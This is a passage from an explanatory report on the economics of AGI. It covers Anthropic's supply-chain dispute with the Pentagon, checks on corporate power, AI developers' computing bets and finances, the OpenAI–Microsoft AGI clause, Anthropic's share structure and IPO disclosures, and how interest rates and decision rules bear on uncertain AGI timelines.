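The practical damage was limited. In April, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the appeals court expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. Yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

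The dispute is evidence against the assumption that the state would be passive, since the Pentagon went from an ultimatum to a formal designation in seven days. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use AI, and was not trying to stop Anthropic from becoming too powerful. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also describes American dominance in AI as a goal and deregulation as one way to achieve it. A government with these aims might leave a cooperative company alone, or even help it grow, as in Carvalho's scenario.

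A developer that refuses to let its AI do certain things can be a check on a government, which can help prevent a few leaders from seizing power. In this dispute, the government penalised a developer for refusing. But a supplier that could veto military operations would itself have a good deal of power over the state, which could increase the same risk.

### What could stop it?

Rivals are the best check on a single company, as long as they stay within a few months of it. They would be a weaker check if one or two companies bought most of the chips. They also can't prevent a gradual loss of control, because the pressure to keep up with rivals is one of its causes.

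Chip suppliers could hold back the leading AI company. Making advanced chips depends on specialised companies in several countries, and any of them could refuse to sell or demand a large share of the profits. But a supplier has little reason to turn away its best customer unless a government orders it to. A refusal would also affect only new chips, and better software would let the leading company do more with the chips it already had.

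Data centres need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A government that could not understand a company's AI could still cut off the company's electricity, at least if the company did not generate its own. This would be disruptive if hospitals and banks relied on the same data centres, so officials might wait too long.

Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool. American competition law can block mergers and punish companies for shutting out rivals, but it generally lets a company grow by offering a better product. The government could therefore stop an AI developer from buying a chain of hospitals more easily than it could stop the developer from opening one.

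Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited almost seven months between the Pentagon's designation and the September ruling. If AI were improving at ten times the normal pace, more than five years of normal progress would happen in that time. Judges can act faster with temporary orders, and the California court issued one in March. But a ruling only works if people obey it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who insisted, a week after Lin's August ruling, that the designation still applied. The Pentagon may have had grounds to say so under the other law, which was still before the appeals court.

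A government's strongest check is force. It could take over a company's offices and data centres within days, and Carvalho points out that states have controlled factories during major wars. Force doesn't help if the people seizing power already run the government, and it may fail if the army depends on the company's AI. Force would also work better if used early. In Sytsma's simulations, the trailing economy could try to cut off the leader's chips and other supplies once the income gap reached fivefold. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases when the leader's technology was not improving itself, but in only 6% when it was. Those simulations concern rival economies, but a government facing a company could have the same problem.

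Broad public ownership might prevent a slower concentration of power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they would give citizens. A basic income gives people money, but they can influence companies only by voting for politicians. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens, who can vote as shareholders themselves. At the extreme, each citizen could own some machines and switch them off, much as workers can now go on strike.

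The argument for giving people more than an income is that governments might stop paying it once they no longer needed anyone's work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Voting shares would still give people some protection if the payments did stop. They would be less useful if people let an AI adviser cast all their votes, and no shareholder vote would be quick enough to stop a sudden seizure of power.

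## How have AI developers bet on AGI?

None of the leading AI developers knows when AGI will arrive or who will keep the profits, but all of them must decide years ahead how much to spend on it. Their bets depend on different beliefs. Google's spending could be profitable even if AGI never arrives. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product, has staked nearly everything on building something more capable than AGI.

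### Selling each model to pay for the next

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. They sell access to each model and use the revenue, along with investors' money, to build the next one. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used invented numbers to explain how a developer can make money on every model and still lose money overall. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so the developer makes $2 billion on it. But that year the developer also spends $10 billion training a bigger model, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

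If every number then grows tenfold, the next loss is $70 billion. But if the developer keeps training costs at $10 billion, and each model earns $40 billion and costs $10 billion to run, it makes $20 billion a year. So the strategy can work without AGI arriving by any particular date, provided that customers keep paying for better models and training costs start rising more slowly before investors lose patience.

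Anthropic is closer to profitability than OpenAI. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports that computing cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025 but only 48% in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that half. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register of an $80.7 billion net loss for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment, because the notes that investors could convert into Anthropic's shares rose in value with the company's valuation. The operating loss was $693 million.

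Anthropic still needs to keep building new models to sustain its revenue. More than 80% of that revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Dylan Patel had suggested in August that OpenAI might become profitable that quarter, which was too optimistic. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was about $17 billion.

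OpenAI has also been more willing to order computing capacity in advance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that having too little computing was a bigger and likelier risk than having too much. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

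### Ordering computers two years ahead

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to order computing before it knows how much its customers will want. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and expects it to triple every year. In two years it would have $450 billion, enough to support $300 billion a year of computing, so it orders that much. If revenue instead grows by a factor of only 1.5 each year, it will reach about $112 billion. The developer will then owe about $188 billion a year more for computing than it takes in, and it will also have salaries to pay.

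The order can fail even if revenue grows faster than that. Revenue has to multiply by almost 2.5 each year just to cover the computing. If it doubles every year, it reaches $200 billion, which covers two thirds of the bill. If it triples every year as expected but starts a year late, it reaches $150 billion, which covers half.

Ordering less computing is safer but limits how much the developer can sell. The table shows what would be left each year after paying for computing, assuming that each dollar of computing supports $1.50 of revenue, as in the example.

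| Computing ordered, per year | If demand triples each year | If demand grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $150 billion left | $188 billion short |
| $150 billion | $75 billion left | $38 billion short |
| $75 billion | $38 billion left | $38 billion left |

The largest order does better on average than the smallest only if the chance of tripling is above two thirds. Even then, a better average does little to help a developer that goes bankrupt.

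The table slightly overstates the harm of having too many or too few chips. A developer with too many can use them for research or rent them out, and one with too few can move some from research to serving customers. Amodei made this point on the podcast. He thinks developers will use roughly half of their computing for research, so an error in forecasting demand affects the pace of research as well as profits.

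Amodei's version of the buying problem has bigger numbers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. A 20% shortfall is fatal in his version because the computing would use up all of the expected revenue. The developer in the table could survive one because it keeps a third of its expected revenue in reserve.

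He therefore ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He also said some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He had made a similar complaint a few months earlier in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to three years. Patel argued that anyone who believed the forecast should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei replied that nobody could produce that much yet, and that if the "country of geniuses" arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had ordered for 2027 would be ruined. He also expects revenue to come some time after the capability, because a new drug, for example, still has to be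 tested and manufactured. His answer is coherent, but it shows that even a confident AGI forecast helps little with ordering computing, because the buyer needs to know when the revenue will arrive rather than when AGI will.

So far, his caution looks sensible. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which is about 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, its annualised revenue could still reach roughly $100 billion around the end of 2026, as the tenfold trend implied, but a year later it would be nearer $440 billion than $1 trillion. OpenAI's growth may have slowed more. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as in the example, and had hardly changed in two months, but the company says it is growing rapidly.

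### Can Anthropic pay for what it has ordered?

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had commitments of roughly $900 billion by November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September. The company had about $131 billion on hand before going public that month, and the share sale raised about $117 billion more. Together, these sums could cover the first year's commitments three times over, even if the company earned nothing.

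Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to cover the later years. If it paid the $900 billion evenly over nine years, it would pay $100 billion a year. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of computing, it would need $150 billion a year in revenue, a little over twice its rate in the third quarter. That is a much smaller bet than two years of tripling, but the payments may not be even, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to order more.

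Anthropic gets some of its money from its own suppliers. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google and AMD bought shares too, though Zinner notes that $12.5 billion of this replaced financing they had already promised. Graylin calls such arrangements circular, because cloud companies invest in developers that then sign contracts to buy computing from them. He also says that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's growth failed, a supplier that had lent it money and bought its shares could lose those investments along with a customer.

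### Google, Meta and Amazon

Google can fund AI research with revenue from search, advertising and cloud computing. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, because Google could use any surplus data centres for its other products. His argument requires only that AI improves those products or that other companies want to rent computers.

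Google has also bet on a rival, Anthropic. It owned 13.4% of the company after the share sale, and Huxiu puts Google's computing contract with Anthropic at about $114.5 billion. Google would therefore gain a lot even if Anthropic's model, Claude, beat its own model, Gemini.

Meta's bet requires a stronger belief, that a latecomer can never catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that being too slow was the bigger risk if superintelligence came early. Open-weight models are some evidence that latecomers can catch up, since they have usually matched a leader's methods in less than a year, although a very fast intelligence explosion might change that. Meta also had no cloud business at the time through which it could rent out spare computers.

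Meta found a way to share the risk. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the site on leases with an initial term of only four years. Meta can leave after that, but it may owe the venture a capped payment if the site has lost too much value. These terms would be of little use to a company that was certain it would need the computers for 20 years.

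Amazon sells models and rents out the computers that run them. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, an open-weight model. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Giving away a model makes sense for Amazon because it earns money whenever customers rent its computers, and it presumably cares less than OpenAI does about whose model they run. Amazon also owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the sale and has a contract with it worth about $110 billion. Amazon is betting that customers will want enormous amounts of computing, whether for the best models or for cheap ones.

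All three companies are spending so much that their older businesses may protect them less than they once did. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported that free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, had turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. By late October, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, some of it unrelated to AI.

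Companies with negative free cash flow have to draw down savings, sell shares or borrow. Patel and Dylan Patel discussed in August whether more than $10 trillion of AI spending by the end of the decade could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that earn little from AI. Lenders also have a stake in when AGI arrives, since they could lose money if AI revenue comes too late to repay them.

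### Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company has no customers, so it doesn't have to forecast demand, but its bet depends on finding the right method before investors stop funding it.

Sutskever said in November 2025 that his company had raised $3 billion. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing each month in the third quarter of 2026, when its total was nearly $10 billion. Sutskever has argued that such comparisons are unfair because larger developers use much of their computing for customers and products that his company doesn't have. His answer is reasonable if progress depends on a few good ideas that researchers can test with little computing, but poor if the important ideas work only in very large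 training runs.

He also sounded less committed to building superintelligence before releasing any product. He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because the public might benefit from seeing powerful AI in use before then. The first reason suggests the company was not sure it could build superintelligence quickly.

Yann LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to build the world models he has long favoured over language models. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its strategy depends on LeCun being right that language models lack something essential, or at least that world models will be better for robots and factories. AMI Labs would probably be worth most if OpenAI and Anthropic hit an obstacle they couldn't overcome, so it is a useful hedge for an investor with stakes in both.

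| Developer | Main belief the strategy needs | If AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Customers will keep paying for each better model | Ordinary sales must cover the computing they ordered |
| Google | AI will improve its existing products and cloud business | It has useful data centres, perhaps too many |
| Meta | Arriving late costs more than overspending | Advertising has to absorb the loss |
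| Amazon | Customers will rent vast amounts of computing for any model | It loses little if cheap models sell well |
| Safe Superintelligence | A small team can find the method first | It needs patient investors or a product |
| AMI Labs | World models can do what language models can't | It has more time to prove this |

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI once had a contract with Microsoft that depended on AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would cover only technology developed before AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it also allowed OpenAI to deny its largest investor access to later technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

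The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Few researchers would define general intelligence that way, but a profit threshold is useful in a contract because accountants can check it.

| Agreement | Who decides that AGI exists | Microsoft's rights to models and products | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
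|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | Only technology from before AGI | Tied to the same licence |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI |
| April 2026 | Nobody has to | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive | Until 2030, up to a cap |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later they announced that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same. OpenAI also became free to sell through any cloud company, and Microsoft stopped paying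 OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The old terms gave OpenAI and Microsoft each a financial reason to be dishonest about whether AGI had been achieved. Press reports have put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of its revenue. On revenue of $40 billion a year, about its rate in the third quarter of 2026, a declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI $8 billion a year. Microsoft would have gained the same amount by denying it. A panel made this less of a problem, but its members would still have had to choose between definitions of AGI, some of which GPT-6 Astra meets and others it does not. The companies dropped the clause five months before Jensen Huang declared that Astra was AGI, which probably spared them a legal dispute.

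Because their agreement now has fixed dates and a cap, Microsoft and OpenAI can estimate its value without forecasting AGI. Microsoft is still betting heavily on OpenAI's success, but mostly as a shareholder.

### What did Anthropic tell its investors?

Anthropic filed its offering document with the US financial regulator on 26 October 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) had already quoted the co-founder Jack Clark's view that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement.

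Anthropic's strategy of selling each model to pay for the next now also assumes that automated research will improve its models faster than rivals can copy them, or that rivals will automate research first if Anthropic doesn't. METR's estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes the plan more credible, but doesn't show that Anthropic would keep a lead.

In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies selling shares must legally disclose serious risks, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz thinks they played down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating the control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

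### Who votes at Anthropic?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". How they do this depends largely on who chooses them.

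Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats alone. Public investors who bought shares in November have a claim on profits but could not elect a director even if they all voted together. Google and Amazon hold shares that carry no general vote.

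The votes of Anthropic's founders do not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

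In principle, the trust could stop the founders from doing something reckless, since a majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, but it may be weaker in practice. Trustees choose their own successors, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted shortly before the offering that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

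When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect a similar reaction from employees if they removed a popular founder, especially when many employees' wealth depended on the share price. The structure protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want profits sooner, but it is much less clear that it protects anyone from Anthropic's own leaders.

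### Why did the leaders ask for a slower pace?

*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) traces the September debate to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him.

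The people spending the most on AGI want it to arrive more slowly. This is consistent with their spending, because a leader can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months, its rivals would be selling newer models than the ones that earn most of its revenue, and it would still have to pay for its computing. If every developer stopped, customers would have nothing better to switch to. A pause by one company would also reduce the danger from AI very little if its rivals continued.

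Anthropic has stuck to this position. Mowshowitz found it willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other companies, but it wanted the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs and require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

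Critics think the leading developers have other motives. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* describes the company's warnings as marketing, since saying a product might end the world also makes it sound worth buying. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. A pause could also save the leading developers money. In Amodei's example, a developer spends more on training a new model than on everything else combined, so it would make a large profit if it could keep selling its old model while no competitor improved.

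The charge is plausible, but some of the evidence counts against it. If the warnings were mainly for investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasise them in its offering document, but by Mowshowitz's reading it played them down. Rules on the most capable models would also apply to Anthropic before they applied to a small rival, although Anthropic could more easily afford the lawyers. Samrat X and Sharma sensibly point out that the leaders may be acting in their own interest and still be right about the danger. It is more useful to ask whether a proposed rule would reduce the danger and whether it would shut out a competitor that posed little risk.

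On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over these calls, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. An agreement to hold back better products could hurt customers, just as an agreement to raise prices would. But American competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and several leaders saying the same thing in public may not be enough. The law also gives companies considerable freedom to ask the government for rules, even ones that would benefit them.

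Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said that such work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may discuss. Until regulators do, a developer that wants its rivals to slow down takes less legal risk by asking Congress for a slowdown than by asking the rivals directly.

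## What should a company do when it cannot know whether AGI is near?

The leading developers have already bet on when AGI will arrive, but other companies and their investors still have to decide how much to risk. Forecasts of the date range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

### What is a bet on AGI worth?

A rough formula for the expected return is

R = p × q × s × V − C.

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives before the money runs out, q is the chance that the company is then among the leaders, s is the share of the value that one leader keeps, V is the total value AGI creates, and C is the cost of the bet, both in today's money.

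Suppose two investors are each considering a $100 billion stake in a developer. Both think AGI would create $20 trillion of value, but they disagree about everything else:

| | First investor | Second investor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives in time | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the company is among the leaders | 20% | 40% |
| Share of the value it keeps | 2% | 10% |
| Expected gain | $72 billion | $240 billion |
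| Expected return after the $100 billion cost | −$28 billion | $140 billion |

The first investor is almost sure that AGI is coming but still expects to lose money. Complete certainty would raise the expected gain only to $80 billion. The 2% assumption is not pessimistic, since Nordhaus's 2.2% was the share that all innovators kept combined.

The second investor has the better bet but only a 12% chance of winning it. A fund that makes many such bets can accept those odds, but a company that stakes everything on one will probably go bankrupt.

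The formula leaves out what the investment earns if AGI never comes, which for a company like Google could be most of the return. The factors also affect one another. If AGI comes from widely known methods, it may come sooner, but several rivals will have it and each will earn less from it.

### Do financial markets expect AGI soon?

A company might try to estimate p from financial markets, where people lose money by being wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that if investors expected AGI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to have killed them by then. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

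A simple version of the textbook formula is

r = ρ + θg + d.

r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and d is zero, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

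Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what 30% growth would imply. The ten-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

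A rate of about 3% rules out less than it seems to. Suppose growth stays at 2% unless AGI raises it to 30% a year, starting in five years. With the same values of ρ, θ and d, real rates would be roughly:

| Chance of the boom | Ten-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17% | 26% |

Today's interest rates are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of a boom this soon, but they fit a 10% chance fairly well. A small chance barely moves rates, because people save mainly for the possibility that they won't be rich. Nobody knows exactly what rates would be without AI, so such a small effect would be hard to detect. Rates also reflect expected growth rather than AI's capability, so investors could believe that AGI is near and still expect it to spread slowly.

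It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the rise in interest rates in 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that ten-year rates had risen since February mostly because real rates rose, not expected inflation. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through investors' expectations of more growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the US budget deficit instead.

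AI companies are also borrowing heavily, which would push interest rates up even if none of the lenders believed in AGI. The largest data-centre companies sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were on course to sell far more in 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*).

### Could AGI lower interest rates?

Some economists think the theory may have the direction wrong, and that AGI could lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. If most of the gains go to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to be poorer and put more money into safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025),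 modelled households competing to build up wealth before AGI arrives, and found that this could push rates up well in advance. The effect on rates seems to depend heavily on who people expect to gain from AGI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Investors therefore seem to take AI news seriously, but in the simple theory falling yields would mean that they expected less growth or a lower risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations, including Maresca's, and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

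Share prices are even harder to interpret. A high price may mean only that investors expect one company to do well, and a risk of extinction would lower prices while expected growth might raise them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) nevertheless uses stock market valuations to estimate the chance of a productivity boom after 2030 that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The estimate is roughly 4% a year, or about one in three over a decade. In the paper's model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because uncertainty makes people save more. If the model is right, today's interest rates are compatible with a good deal of optimism about AI.

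Markets therefore give a company some reason to doubt a confident forecast of explosive growth within a few years, but the company can't use them to determine whether the chance of AGI by 2035 is 10% or 40%.

### Is heavy spending a sign that AGI is near?

Wachter and Wachter also use technology companies' spending to infer how much growth those companies expect. They reason that companies would not risk bankruptcy by spending this much unless they expected profits to match. This inference holds only if the companies are spending because they expect those profits.

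Fear of rivals could produce the same spending. Suppose a company sees only a 10% chance of AGI in the next few years. Keeping up with its rivals costs $50 billion, but if one of them got AGI first, the company would lose a business worth $600 billion. Its expected loss from staying out is $60 billion, so it spends the $50 billion even though it thinks AGI probably isn't near. Zuckerberg and Pichai both justified their companies' spending in roughly this way.

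Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing the most are often those with the boldest forecasts, so forecasts and spending are not independent evidence. A developer predicts AGI soon, investors fund it because of the prediction, and others then cite the spending as proof that well-informed companies expect AGI. A company that counts both is partly counting the same opinion twice. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition.

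A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. The whole industry came to treat it as a target, because any firm that fell behind expected to lose to its competitors. Forecasts of AGI can work the same way only if the obstacle to AGI is a lack of money.

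### Paying a little to keep a choice open

A company that can't find out p may be able to put off the decision. A small project that lets it make a bigger investment later works much like a financial option, which is the right to buy something later at a set price.

Suppose a software firm could rebuild its product around AI agents for $100 million. The new product would earn $250 million if AGI came soon and nothing otherwise, and the firm puts the chance of AGI coming soon at 30%. Building it now has an expected loss of $25 million (0.3 × $250 million − $100 million = −$25 million).

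Instead, the firm could spend $5 million on a prototype and a small team, wait a year, and build the full product only if AGI then looks near. Starting late reduces the earnings to $220 million. If a year is enough to find out for certain whether AGI is near, the expected return is 0.3 × ($220 million − $100 million) − $5 million, or $31 million. If the firm judges correctly only 80% of the time, it can still expect to make about $10 million.

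Waiting stops being worthwhile if things move too fast. Even with perfect information after a year, the firm would lose money on the option if starting late cut its earnings below about $117 million. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that, on the shortest timelines, governments may have little time to watch the evidence and adjust, so they have to start some preparation before it is clear.

### Which mistake would cost more?

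Preparation is worthwhile if

p > O / (U + O),

where U is what the company would lose by being unprepared for AGI and O is what it would waste by preparing needlessly. If retraining a team costs $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost $19 million, the company should retrain the team even if the chance of AGI is only a little over 5%. If an automated warehouse would waste $60 million in a world without AGI and save $40 million in a world with it, the company should wait until the chance is above 60%.

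People often use this kind of reasoning to argue for planning as if AGI were near. Sarma and colleagues accept part of the argument but warn that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The losses from preparing too much are also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the products that a company never developed. Companies have a protection against this mistake that governments lack, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. This limits U, at least for shareholders.

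Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for actions that are useful whenever AGI arrives, then being explicit about which of the others depend on a date. Here is one way for a company to sort its decisions:

| Decision | When it pays | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI regularly on the company's own work | On any timeline | Today's models already vary a lot from task to task |
| Being able to switch AI suppliers | On any timeline | Rivals catch up within months, and a supplier can raise prices or get into trouble |
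| Writing down how experienced staff do their jobs | On any timeline | It helps new employees as well as AI |
| Reserving far more computing power than the company needs now | Only if AGI is near | The company has to pay even if demand never comes |
| Ending the training of junior staff | Only if AGI is near | Otherwise there will be nobody to replace the senior ones |
| Buying a software business that takes 15 years to pay back | Only if AGI is far | Customers may be able to make the product themselves |
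| Signing a ten-year contract for outsourced office work | Only if AGI is far | The price of the work could collapse |

A company can avoid depending on a single supplier fairly cheaply by keeping its instructions and test tasks in its own files and occasionally running a second model on them. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude within 180 days shows why this might matter, although few customers will face anything so abrupt.

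### An investor

An investor who can't tell who will profit from AGI can avoid guessing q and s for any single company by owning a little of everything, from developers and chipmakers to power companies and the firms that use AI. An investor who does this gives up the chance of an enormous gain from picking the right developer.

Long-term bonds are a harder case. If real rates rose from 3% to 6%, an inflation-protected bond that made a single payment after 30 years would lose about 58% of its value. Under Maresca's 2026 model, the same bond would gain value. An investor who bets heavily on or against these bonds is therefore relying on a particular economic theory as well as a forecast of AGI.

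### A software firm

A firm whose product a model might replace should favour projects that pay back quickly. If there is a 20% chance each year that customers will become able to replace the product with AI, the product has a 72% chance of surviving for 18 months but only a 41% chance of surviving for four years. The firm should put its longer-term money into things a model can't easily copy, such as private data or a licence.

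A firm's share price may fall before its sales do. In February 2026, the stock market fell after an essay by Citrini imagined AI replacing software engineers and other office workers, though it isn't certain that the essay caused the fall. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that news about what AI agents can do should change the share prices of exposed firms, and that expectations may shift faster than visible changes in the labour market. So a software firm that will need to raise money might do well to raise it early.

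### A manufacturer

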